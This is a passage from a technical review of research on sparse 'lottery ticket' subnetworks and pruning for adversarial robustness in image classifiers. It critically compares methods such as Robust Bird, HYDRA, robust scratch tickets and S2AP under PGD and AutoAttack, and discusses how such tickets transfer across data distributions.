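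They prove that, for very wide fully connected networks, the average squared difference between the dense and sparse outputs on clean images stays below $4(\alpha+4C\varepsilon)^2$ throughout training. Here $\alpha^2$ is the smallest value of the objective above, $\varepsilon$ is the attack limit and $C$ measures how sharply the outputs respond to the input. Even with a perfect mask ($\alpha=0$), the bound is $64C^2\varepsilon^2$. For the MNIST limit of 0.3 and $C=1$, that is 5.8, while the one-hot outputs for two different digits have a squared difference of only 2. Unless $C$ is well below 1, the bound is too loose at that attack strength to ensure that the sparse network classifies images as the dense one does.

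The experiments are more persuasive. On MNIST, a fully connected network that kept 51.3% of its weights reached 99.13% clean accuracy and 91.21% under attack, slightly above the dense network's 98.96% and 91.14%. With 16.9% of the weights, accuracy fell to 96.58% and 89.30%, so for this network the method produced a robust ticket only at the lowest sparsity. A small convolutional network with 3% of its weights reached about 98% clean accuracy and 96% under attack, close to the dense network.

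Scale is the main limit. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten classes, the kernel would have 500,000 rows and columns and take a terabyte of memory at the usual precision. Shi and colleagues work on small batches instead, and the largest networks in their main tests are a fully connected one and a six-layer convolutional one. For VGG-16 they kept only the diagonal entries of the kernel, and they did not test on ImageNet. They present the work more as a verification of the hypothesis than as a practical pruning method.

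Shi and colleagues compare their VGG-16 result with figures copied from Wang and colleagues, but they swapped two of the numbers. Wang and colleagues' ticket scored 45.15% under attack with 10% of its weights and 40.10% with 5%. Shi and colleagues' method scored 46.68% and 45.87%. With the copied figures in the right order, it leads by 1.5 points at 10% and 5.8 points at 5%, so its advantage grows as the network shrinks.

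### Robust overfitting

During long adversarial training, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, trained a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 51.10% at its best checkpoint to 43.61% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38%. Its accuracy was 38.82 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images, a difference called the robust generalization gap.

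A network with fewer weights should find it harder to memorize attacks on particular images. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of making it sparse. Their *Robust Bird* is an early-found ticket:

1. Train the dense network in the ordinary way, without attacks.
2. After each epoch, note which weights magnitude pruning would keep.
3. Stop when this mask has barely changed for several epochs in a row.
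4. Reset the kept weights to their starting values and train them adversarially.

*Flying Bird* is a form of dynamic sparse training. It begins with a random mask and, every 2,000 steps of adversarial training, replaces the smallest weights with connections that have the largest gradients. *Flying Bird+* also changes the number of weights, pruning more when the generalization gap keeps growing and restoring more when the validation loss stalls.

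The table shows their ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest validation accuracy under attack. "Small dense" is an unpruned network with as many weights as the sparse networks keep. "Random, set densities" is a network pruned at random after a formula has fixed the share of weights to keep in each layer.

| Network | Sparsity | Attacked, best | Attacked, final | Clean, best checkpoint | Gap (points) |
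|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 81.15% | 38.8 |
| Small dense | as 80% | 49.04% | 44.18% | 76.64% | 21.7 |
| Random, set densities | 80% | 51.12% | 46.74% | 79.73% | 25.4 |
| Robust Bird | 80% | 50.18% | 46.10% | 78.46% | 23.4 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 80.74% | 23.9 |
| Small dense | as 90% | 46.81% | 45.48% | 77.13% | 13.9 |
| Random, set densities | 90% | 49.74% | 48.05% | 81.06% | 16.0 |
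| Robust Bird | 90% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 77.96% | 16.6 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 79.95% | 15.2 |

(The sparsities for Flying Bird+ are starting values. Its computation costs imply that it finished with far fewer weights.)

A smaller gap does not always mean a more robust network. The small dense network at the 90% level has the smallest gap in the table, but its best accuracy under attack is also the lowest. For Robust Bird at 90%, the gap shrank by 22 points while final test accuracy under attack rose by only 3, so most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the attacked training images.

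The benefit also depends on when training stops. After 200 epochs, every sparse network beats the dense one under attack. At the best checkpoints, Robust Bird trails the dense network by 0.9 points under attack and 2.7 on clean images at 80% sparsity. Stopping early therefore removes much of the dense network's disadvantage without any pruning. Flying Bird+ is the exception, scoring 0.6 points higher than the dense network under attack and 0.4 lower on clean images, but its mask keeps changing during training, so it does not count as a ticket.

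The random masks with suitable densities in each layer beat Robust Bird on both measures at both sparsities, which is some evidence against the ticket explanation. On this network, the particular connections that early training picks out don't seem to matter. Kim's ResNet-18 results on clean data suggested the same. This may also explain how masks from FGSM training could work for Li and colleagues, since a network with no robustness to PGD can still provide sensible layer densities.

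Results on other datasets and networks vary. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Flying Bird+ cut the gap from 54.6 points to 20.1 and finished training with 23.37% accuracy under attack, against 19.62% for the dense network, though the dense network's best checkpoint was slightly more accurate (26.93% against 26.66%). With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Robust Bird at 80% sparsity overfitted more than the dense network, losing 6.0 points after its best checkpoint compared with 5.6. It also overfitted more with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, but its best checkpoint was more accurate than the dense network's on clean images (46.33% against 46.11%) and under attack (23.46% against 22.76%), so it is a robust ticket if training stops early enough.

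Chen and colleagues also tested their networks with AutoAttack and report that the gap still shrank, by up to 30.76 points. By their count, Robust Bird's training on CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity takes about 27% of the dense network's arithmetic operations. Li and colleagues' timings suggest that this reduction would save little time on hardware that cannot skip zeros.

### What has held up since

Pavlitska and colleagues' 2023 review did not resolve the original dispute. They cited Ye and colleagues' negative result alongside a later version of Wang and colleagues' paper, and repeated that paper's explanation that Ye and colleagues had pruned whole filters. However, the test of inherited starting values had involved no pruning.

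The review supports the claim that a network pruned from a large one is more robust than a small network of the same size trained from scratch. Ye and colleagues found this, as did Sehwag and co-authors (2020), who train the pruning mask on an adversarial loss. Chen and colleagues' results also support it, since their small dense networks had the lowest peak accuracy under attack at both sparsities.

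It is less certain whether one should reset the weights. Jordao and Pedrini found that fine-tuning a pruned network gave more robustness than the winning-ticket procedure, except under PGD. At 90% sparsity, Wang and colleagues found that VGG16 tickets were 0.8 points more accurate under attack than networks that kept their trained weights, but 1.0 point less accurate on clean images. For ResNet-18, the two were within 0.3 points of each other under attack, and the ticket was 13.6 points worse on clean images, if the doubtful 70.29% figure is right.

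Pavlitska and colleagues also report that too much pruning fairly consistently reduces robustness before clean accuracy. When sparsity rose from 90% to 95%, Wang and colleagues' VGG16 tickets instead lost more accuracy on clean images (10.4 points) than under attack (5.1 points).

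## Searching for a subnetwork under attack

Most of the adversarial tickets found so far came from magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights whatever the training objective. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *HYDRA* that this practice comes from ordinary training and works badly after adversarial training. They adversarially trained a dense VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and it reached 51.9% accuracy under attack. After they deleted the smallest 99% of its weights and fine-tuned the rest on attacked images, its accuracy under attack fell to 34.1%.

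A large weight can make a network more vulnerable to attack. If an attacker can shift each input value by $\epsilon$, a weight $w$ lets them move the output by $\epsilon|w|$. When the feature's value is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attack can change the output more than the feature does. Pruning by size alone cannot distinguish these weights from useful ones, because the difference also depends on the input. The alternative is to learn the mask from attacked images.

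### Learning a mask against the attack

The objective is that of adversarial training, except that the weights $\theta$ stay frozen and the minimum is over masks $m$ that keep at most $k$ weights:

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N,\;\|m\|_0\le k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(m\odot\theta,\;x+\delta,\;y)\Big]$$

Nobody can try every mask. Even a layer with 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep ten of them. The search therefore works through scores:

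1. Give every weight $i$ a score $s_i$.
2. Build the mask by keeping the $k$ weights with the highest scores.
3. Attack the masked network with a few steps of PGD.
4. Compute $\partial L/\partial m_i$, the rate at which the loss on the attacked images would change if mask entry $i$ grew.
5. Change each score by $-\eta\,\partial L/\partial m_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

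Step 5 replaces the score's gradient, which is almost always zero, with the gradient for the mask entry. Edge-popup uses the same straight-through gradient on clean images.

To see the search work, take an invented classifier that adds up $w_ix_i$ and answers "cat" if the total is positive. It has four frozen weights, the mask may keep two of them, and an attacker may shift each input value by 0.3. For one picture of a cat:

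| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 3 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Input value | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Contribution, clean | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Contribution if kept and attacked | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.10 |

Magnitude pruning keeps weights 1 and 2. Their total is 1.1 on the clean picture and −0.1 under attack, so the network mislabels the attacked picture of the cat. A search on clean pictures would keep this mask, since 1.1 is well above zero.

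Suppose the adversarial search starts each weight's score at its magnitude divided by the largest magnitude. The loss is 0.4 minus the total under attack, or zero once the total passes 0.4, and $\eta=1$. Each update then adds a weight's current contribution to its score.

| Updates | Scores of weights 1 to 4 | Weights kept | Total under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.27, 0.17 | 1 and 2 | −0.10 |
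| 1 | 0.70, 0.53, 0.75, 0.22 | 1 and 3 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.40, 1.03, 0.99, 0.27 | 2 and 3 | 0.44 |

The first update adds 0.48 to the score of weight 3. This is the weight's clean contribution, because the attack doesn't change input 3 when the network ignores it. A deleted weight therefore looks better than it will be once restored. If the loss never reached zero, the score of weight 1 would rise again while the weight was out of the mask, and the weight would return two updates later. Weights can also move in and out of the mask this way in real searches.

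### HYDRA

Sehwag and colleagues' method, HYDRA, starts from an adversarially trained network. It sets the initial scores in proportion to the trained weights, searches for a mask for 20 epochs, and then fine-tunes the surviving weights on attacked images for 100 more. Since it never resets the weights, it does not produce a winning ticket. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under 50-step PGD. The dense network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under attack.

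| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Magnitude pruning, then fine-tuning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA with random starting scores | 74.8 / 45.2 | 72.5 / 42.3 | 65.4 / 36.8 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

HYDRA beats magnitude pruning by more as sparsity rises. However, a search that starts from random scores does worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity (third row), which weakens the argument against weight size. Weight size is evidently a good starting point, which the search then corrects. Sehwag and colleagues found that HYDRA, like magnitude pruning, mostly discards very small weights, but also drops some large weights in favour of smaller ones.

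These results hold under AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by almost 4 points for both networks, to 48.3% for the dense one and 44.8% for the 95% sparse one.

The same search can also run on a network that isn't robust. Sehwag and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on clean images, which left it with 0% accuracy under attack, then searched it for a robust mask at 50% sparsity without any fine-tuning. The subnetwork had 43.5% accuracy under attack.

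### Robust scratch tickets

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, go further and search an untrained network. The weights keep their random starting values, and only the mask is learned. They call the resulting subnetwork a robust scratch ticket. Because its weights are never trained, finding one cannot test Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, which concerns whether a sparse network can train well.

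"Without any training" applies only to the weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the search takes 160 epochs with seven-step PGD, and each step needs the same passes through the network as adversarial training. The method saves storage rather than computation, because the random weights can be regenerated and only the mask must be kept.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Fu and colleagues report the scratch tickets' accuracy as differences from a dense ResNet-18, and the figures here are calculated from those differences.

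| Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense, adversarially trained | 81.7% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-18, scratch ticket, 80% sparse | 79.3% | 48.1% |
| WideResNet-32, dense, adversarially trained | 85.9% | 52.3% |
| WideResNet-32, scratch ticket, 90% sparse | 83.5% | 51.3% |

Both tickets perform slightly worse than their own dense networks on both measures, so neither is a robust ticket in the strict sense. Fu and colleagues instead emphasize that the WideResNet ticket beats the dense ResNet-18 with 60% fewer weights.

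The best results come from masks that keep 5% to 40% of the random weights. Below 5%, too few weights remain. Above about 60%, the network is much like the random one it came from, which performs at chance. In ordinary pruning, by contrast, keeping more weights is safer.

Fu and colleagues tried four ways of setting the random starting weights. The best at every sparsity they tested gave all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and each weight a random sign. Magnitude pruning cannot rank such weights, so this result is better evidence than HYDRA's that a robust mask need not depend on weight size.

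They also varied the units that the search removes. Removing whole rows of a filter, or whole kernels (the small grids of weights that link one input channel to one output channel), still gave robust networks, though less accurate ones. Removing whole channels failed. They argue that a large block of random weights is unlikely to be useful by luck. Removing channels also gives the search far fewer masks to choose from. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels has 36,864 weights, and there are roughly $10^{8000}$ ways to keep a fifth of them, but only about $10^{13}$ ways to keep 13 of its 64 channels. The failure of channel removal limits the practical value of scratch tickets, because ordinary hardware runs faster when whole channels are removed but gains little from scattered zeros.

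Between 80% and 99% sparsity, training a ticket's surviving weights on attacked images mostly improved on leaving them untrained, by at most 3.5 points under attack. At 80% to 95% sparsity, keeping the mask but training new random weights did no better than leaving the original weights untrained. The original random values therefore matter, as they did for Frankle and Carbin, though here the search had picked the mask to work with exactly those values.

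Fu and colleagues then ran the same search on random weights and on trained ones. Masks from adversarially trained networks were the most robust, which supports HYDRA's choice of starting point. Masks from networks trained on clean images were less robust than masks from random weights. This suggests that the search itself probably produced the robustness of the 43.5% subnetwork that Sehwag and colleagues found, rather than uncovering robustness left by ordinary training.

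### The ImageNet comparison

Fu and colleagues' most striking claim is that a scratch ticket from ResNet-101 beat an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of similar size on ImageNet. They did not compare the ticket with an adversarially trained ResNet-101, or with a ResNet-101 pruned to the same size by a method that trains the weights. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the apparent effect of pruning depends on whether the pruned network is compared with a dense network of the same capacity or a larger one. Fu and colleagues made only the same-capacity comparison, which is more favorable to the ticket. ResNet-101 also has a different design from ResNet-18 and many more layers, so the architecture could account for some of the gain.

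Sehwag and colleagues' ImageNet results allow a rough check, because they used the same limit of 4/255.

| Network | Weights | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense (Fu and colleagues) | 11.2 million | 50.4% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-50, scratch ticket (Fu and colleagues) | 9.4 million | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-101, scratch ticket (Fu and colleagues) | 10.6 million | 54.8% | 26.7% |
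| ResNet-50, dense (Sehwag and colleagues) | 25.5 million | 60.2% | 32.0% |
| ResNet-50, HYDRA at 95% sparsity (Sehwag and colleagues) | 1.3 million | 47.1% | 21.4% |

The ResNet-101 ticket is about 5 points behind a dense ResNet-50 on both measures, so it would almost certainly trail its own dense network. HYDRA roughly matches the ResNet-50 scratch ticket with about a seventh as many weights. The training recipes differ, but the difference in attacks if anything favours the scratch tickets, because Sehwag and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD and Fu and colleagues used 20.

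### Scratch tickets under stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The dense ResNet-18 scored 46.4%, and scratch tickets from it scored between 42.2% and 45.8%. These scores show that the tickets' robustness is not just an artefact of a weak PGD attack. Results for the WideResNet tickets are more erratic. The 90% sparse ticket had beaten the dense ResNet-18 by about a point under PGD but trailed it by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. The 95% sparse ticket, whose result Fu and colleagues cite, led the dense ResNet-18 by 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

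Some of the results look too good. When the limit rose from 8/255 to 12/255, the dense ResNet-18 lost only 5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and the 90% sparse WideResNet ticket lost 0.2 points. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks usually lose far more over that range. The attacks may have run below full strength, or some figures may be wrong. Either problem would make independent tests more important.

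### Switching between masks at random

Fu and colleagues found that an attack computed against one scratch ticket often fails against another ticket from the same random network. Their defence, R2S (random RST switch, where RST means robust scratch ticket), uses this. The network stores six masks that keep between 5% and 30% of the weights, and picks one at random for each prediction. The extra masks add about 3% to the storage.

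In the main tests, the attacker also picks one of the six masks at random and computes the attack against it. The attack therefore targets the wrong mask five times in six, which makes the defence look strong. Fu and colleagues added two attacks that account for this randomness. The first, expectation over transformation, follows the average gradient over all six masks. The second targets the average of the six masks' predictions.

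| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network, PGD | 50.2% | 52.3% |
| Switching, PGD against one random mask | 63.9% | 67.6% |
| Switching, PGD with the average gradient | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Switching, PGD against the average prediction | 59.1% | 62.1% |
| Dense network, AutoAttack | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| Switching, AutoAttack | 51.9% | 56.1% |

Fu and colleagues tested two attacks that account for the randomness, and the defence kept a lead of at least 7 points over the dense network. But both attacks used 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack did more damage with its default settings, which don't account for randomness. The two adaptive attacks were therefore much weaker than the strongest possible one. AutoAttack's variant for randomized defences would be a more informative test. Until someone runs it, one should credit switching with at most the 5.5-point lead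 on ResNet-18 under ordinary AutoAttack, and the true lead could be smaller. Switching also lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points.

The tests also give the attacker only one attempt per image. If an altered image fools just one of the six masks and the attacker can resubmit it, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/6, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability $1-(5/6)^{10}$, or 84%. Random switching therefore offers little protection where one success is enough, such as a login check that allows retries.

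### How the methods rank under AutoAttack

Claims in this area are hard to compare because each group chooses its own attacks and training recipe. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 methods for pruning under attack and found that only nine were originally tested with AutoAttack. It then tested ten methods that delete individual weights, using the same networks, sparsities and attack for each. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for six of the ten, plus two versions of magnitude pruning added as a baseline.

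| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 90% | VGG-16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | 46.5% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 40.5% |
| HARP | 45.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 43.3% | 38.8% | 43.8% | 35.6% |
| Robust Bird | 43.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Li and colleagues' tickets | 41.3% | 31.4% | 39.3% | 31.2% |
| Robust scratch tickets | 14.3% | 15.2% | 27.0% | 14.8% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | 42.2% | 37.0% | 40.1% | 33.1% |
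| Plain magnitude pruning | 39.7% | 30.0% | 35.5% | 27.5% |

HARP (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) learns scores as HYDRA does, but it also learns how many weights to delete from each layer, whereas HYDRA prunes every layer equally. HARP and Flying Bird, the dynamic method of Chen and colleagues, were the only two of the ten to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity. Piras and colleagues attribute the two methods' lead to their ability to prune some layers more than others.

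The bottom two rows test that explanation. LAMP is a formula that sets each layer's sparsity from the sizes of its weights, with no extra training. On ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, it improved magnitude pruning by 7 points, which is four fifths of HYDRA's lead over the plain version. Flying Bird also deletes the smallest weights, though it adds new ones too. The case against pruning by weight size is therefore weaker than Sehwag and colleagues argued. Much of the damage they attributed to magnitude pruning probably came from deleting the same share of every layer. Learned scores still help, since HARP leads LAMP by 8.5 points in the same ResNet-18 setting.

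The ranking is unreliable when scores are close, because HARP, HYDRA and others start from different adversarially trained networks. HARP's dense ResNet-18 scored 49.5% under AutoAttack, and HYDRA's scored 46.9%. At 90% sparsity, HARP lost 4.1 points from its starting score and HYDRA lost 3.6, so HARP's lead there comes from its better starting network. At 99% sparsity, HARP lost 4.0 points and HYDRA lost 8.1, which is a real difference between the methods. The order also changes with the strength of the attack. In tests over a range of perturbation limits, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, HYDRA against large ones, and Flying Bird in a narrow band around 8/255, the limit that nearly all papers report.

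Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. The Robust Bird paper reported 49.09% under PGD for a 90% sparse ResNet-18, while the benchmark found 43.35% under AutoAttack. Retraining may explain some of the gap, but several methods had gaps of 3 to 6 points.

Robust scratch tickets came last of the ten methods in all six CIFAR-10 settings, by 14 to 27 points on ResNet-18 and by less than 4 on VGG-16. Piras and colleagues say they could not reproduce the published CIFAR-10 results, missing them by about 15 points, and they invite Fu and colleagues to supply the original networks. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried again in *S2AP*. Their 90% sparse ResNet-18 ticket scored 34.4% under AutoAttack, against 14.3% in the benchmark and the 45.3% that Fu and colleagues reported. The VGG-16 ticket's score fell from 27.0% in the benchmark to 13.2%. The 2025 search ran for 20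 epochs instead of 160, which could account for some of the shortfall. These results confirm that a mask over random weights can be far more robust than a dense network trained on clean images, but not that it can rival adversarial training.

The benchmark also shows that removing whole channels fails only when the weights are random. TwinRep represents each weight as a product of two numbers during adversarial training so that many weights shrink towards zero. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after whole-filter pruning removed 90% of the network.

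### Steadying the mask

Searches based on scores have a weakness at the cutoff. Two weights with scores of 0.501 and 0.499 are nearly tied, yet one stays and the other goes, and a tiny update can swap them. If the loss has a sharp minimum, meaning that it rises steeply when the scores move slightly, such swaps can produce a much less robust network. Piras, Zhao and colleagues propose to search for a flat minimum instead, where nearby scores also give good masks. Their method, S2AP, adds an inner maximum over a shift $z$ in the scores:

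$$\min_s\;\max_{\|z_l\|\le\gamma\|s_l\|}\;\hat L\big(w\odot M(s+z,k)\big)$$

Here $\hat L$ is the loss on attacked images, $M(s,k)$ is the top-$k$ mask, $w$ holds the frozen weights, and $l$ runs over the layers. The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0.001 and 0.0075, so the shift is less than 1% of the size of each layer's scores. After five ordinary epochs, each step of the search works as follows:

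1. Compute attacked images for the current masked network.
2. Take one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, to find $z$, and shrink it if it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted scores $s+z$, and update the scores with it.
4. Subtract $z$ again.

This makes the mask search take roughly 15% longer. It is added to existing methods, which in the main experiments are HARP and HYDRA.

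Piras and colleagues report gains in AutoAttack accuracy of up to 2 points. Their detailed results for CIFAR-10 show gains in 23 of 24 settings, of at most 1.3 points. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, so their consistency is better evidence than any single gain. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 gained between 0.9 and 4.1 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the changes in accuracy varied much more, from −5.1 to +11.2 points, with losses in 4 of 24 settings.

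These figures combine two changes, because S2AP also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning, which helps adversarial training by itself. Accuracy measured before fine-tuning shows the effect of the mask alone. On VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised the HARP mask's accuracy under attack from 24.2% to 36.4%, but fine-tuning reduced the difference to 0.7 points. On ResNet-18, the masks differed by less than a point in most settings, and the ordinary HARP mask was slightly better at 95% sparsity.

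The evidence that steadier masks cause the gains is also indirect. Piras and colleagues measure stability by counting the mask entries that differ from the first mask of the search. Since the scores start in proportion to the weights, that first mask is close to what magnitude pruning would choose. S2AP's greater "stability" therefore means that it stays closer to the magnitude ranking, which may help, given how much HYDRA relied on that starting point.

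Some of these networks match their dense counterparts under the strict test. The dense ResNet-18 scored 81.55% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 49.36% under AutoAttack. At 90% sparsity, HARP scored 81.62% and 49.47%, and HARP with S2AP scored 82.10% and 50.34%. Both are robust subnetworks by the usual definition, though neither resets its weights. They also had 100 more epochs of adversarial training than the dense network, and training the dense network for equally long would show whether that explains the margin. At 99% sparsity, accuracy under attack fell to 43.0% even with S2AP.

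Piras and colleagues also report what they believe is the first test of adversarial pruning on a transformer, an eight-layer image model trained on CIFAR-10. They used HYDRA because HARP's layer-by-layer sparsities do not carry over directly to transformers. S2AP raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 27.9% at 20% sparsity, from 25.3% to 26.3% at 40%, and from 24.7% to 25.9% at 50%. Clean accuracy was about 64% at all three sparsities. These sparsities are mild, and they do not report the dense transformer's accuracy, so it is unknown whether any pruned version matched it.

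## Retraining a ticket on data from a different distribution

Suppose a search on book reviews finds a sparse network that can tell praise from complaint. One could test that trained network on reviews of electronics. Or one could keep only its mask and starting weights, and train them again on reviews of electronics. Let $S$ be the source distribution, where the search happened, and $T$ the target. Let $m_S$ be the mask, $\theta_0$ the starting weights and $A_T$ the accuracy on the target. The two experiments measure

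$$A_T\big(\text{Train}_S(m_S,\theta_0)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_T\big(\text{Train}_T(m_S,\theta_0)\big)$$

The studies of corrupted images mostly measured the quantity on the left. The studies of transfer measure the one on the right.

A ticket's accuracy on new data can differ greatly before and after retraining. If the electronics shop stored its labels the wrong way round, so that "positive" always meant a complaint, a trained ticket with 90% accuracy would score 10% there. The same mask, retrained on the shop's data, would do about as well as before, because it would only have to reverse the sign of its output. Success after retraining therefore shows only that the connections are useful beyond the data they were found on.

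Even the claim about connections needs a dense baseline that performs well. *Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2025) transferred masks from a large set of real and faked faces to a smaller one. At 60% sparsity, the MesoNet ticket scored 61.2% on the new set and the dense MesoNet scored 59.9%. The ticket matched the dense network, but if the test set is balanced, random guessing would score 50%, so there was little accuracy to lose.

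### Product reviews

*Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (Desai, Zhan and Aly, 2019) runs the experiment on five categories of Amazon reviews (books, electronics, films, CDs and home goods). The task is to label a review positive or negative. Each category has 20,000 reviews for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, split evenly between the labels. The categories differ in how often each word fragment appears. Electronics and home goods are the closest pair, and CDs and home goods are the furthest apart.

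The network is a small convolutional one that looks at runs of three, four and five fragments. Desai and colleagues prune 35% of the remaining weights in each layer, reset the rest and retrain, for 20 rounds. They then take the mask from every round to another category and train it there without further pruning, with three versions to compare:

| Version | Mask found on | Weights start from |
|---|---|---|
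| Ticket-Target | target | the values used in the target search |
| Masks-Reset | source | the values used in the source search |
| Masks-Random | source | new random values |

Ticket-Target shows how well a ticket performs when the search uses the target data. The gap between Masks-Reset and Masks-Random shows how much the initial weights matter.

Tickets found on books and electronics lost 3% to 5% of their accuracy when transferred, at sparsities up to 90%. Tickets found on CDs did better than Ticket-Target, even above 99% sparsity. Desai and colleagues call this surprising, since the dense network did worst on CDs, and say it may be a coincidence. Up to about 96% sparsity, the starting values made little difference. Masks-Random was somewhat better for tickets from books and slightly worse for tickets from electronics and CDs.

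Above 96% sparsity, networks with new random values became unstable and lost accuracy much faster than those with the original values. This also happened when Desai and colleagues stayed within one category, so the cause is the new starting values, not the new data. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) offers an explanation. A network's units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two training runs may place the same feature in different units. A mask fitted to one run then removes the wrong connections in the other. The paper proposes finding the reordering that best matches the two trained networks and applying it to the mask. This requires training a dense network from the new starting values as well, so the method is more useful for explaining the failure than for saving computation.

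Desai and colleagues did not test a random mask. Random masks often do well at mild sparsity, so the good results below 90% may reflect how many weights the task needs more than which ones the search chose.

By the dimensions given for the network, about 83% of its 4 million weights are embeddings, which represent each of 8,000 word fragments as a list of 417 numbers. After 20 rounds of pruning, about 730 weights remain. Some 600 of these are embedding values, so more than 7,000 fragments have no representation. Yet Desai and colleagues describe tickets with their original starting values as relatively stable even above 99.9% sparsity. A network that still works at that size probably relies on a few informative words, and people praise books and CDs in much the same words. That would explain why the masks transfer so well, but it would also mean that the result may not extend to tasks where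 the useful features differ between domains.

The intended application is federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them. A server could find a ticket on data it already has and send the small network to the devices to retrain. Because the devices retrain it, the ticket does not need the stronger kind of robustness.

### Calibrating the network before pruning it

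If the search affects how well a mask transfers, changing the training objective during the search might give a better mask. In *Calibrate and Prune* (2020), Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues tried objectives that discourage overconfidence. They suspect that the largest weights, which magnitude pruning keeps, are also the most likely to make a network overconfident. If a calibration objective limits those weights during training, others may end up larger and be kept instead.

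One of their objectives runs each image $i$ through the network several times, dropping different random units each time, and uses the disagreement between the predictions as a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-\alpha_i)\,\text{CE}_i+\alpha_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_i)\Big]$$

CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other term measures how far the predicted probabilities $p_i$ are from $U$, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, two predictions that are both correct compare as follows:

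| Probability of the right class | Of each other class | CE | Distance from $U$ | Loss at $\alpha=0$ | Loss at $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The network does best when it is confident where the repeated predictions agree and less confident where they disagree. Venkatesh and colleagues tried four other objectives, including mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup and the two objectives that directly penalize confidence helped most.

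One study took ResNet-18 tickets found on CIFAR-10 and retrained them on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C. For each of 12 corruptions, it used the 10,000 images at the highest severity, with 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Tickets from calibrated networks beat ordinary tickets on every corruption except contrast, and the gain reached 10% to 12% on fog, frost and snow. With only 1,000 test images, chance could explain a difference of a point or two, but not a gain of 10 points.

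They expected calibration to help more as the shift grew, and it did. But the amount of data for retraining shrank at the same time:

| Retraining data | Images for retraining | Gain from calibrated search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, as in the search | 50,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| the other half of CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | about 1% |
| fog, frost or snow | 9,000 | up to 10% to 12% |

The two halves of CIFAR-10 come from the same dataset, so little of the 1% gain is due to distribution shift. Scarce data alone could produce the pattern, because a good starting point matters more when there is less data. Retraining the same tickets on 9,000 clean images would distinguish the effect of scarce data from that of distribution shift.

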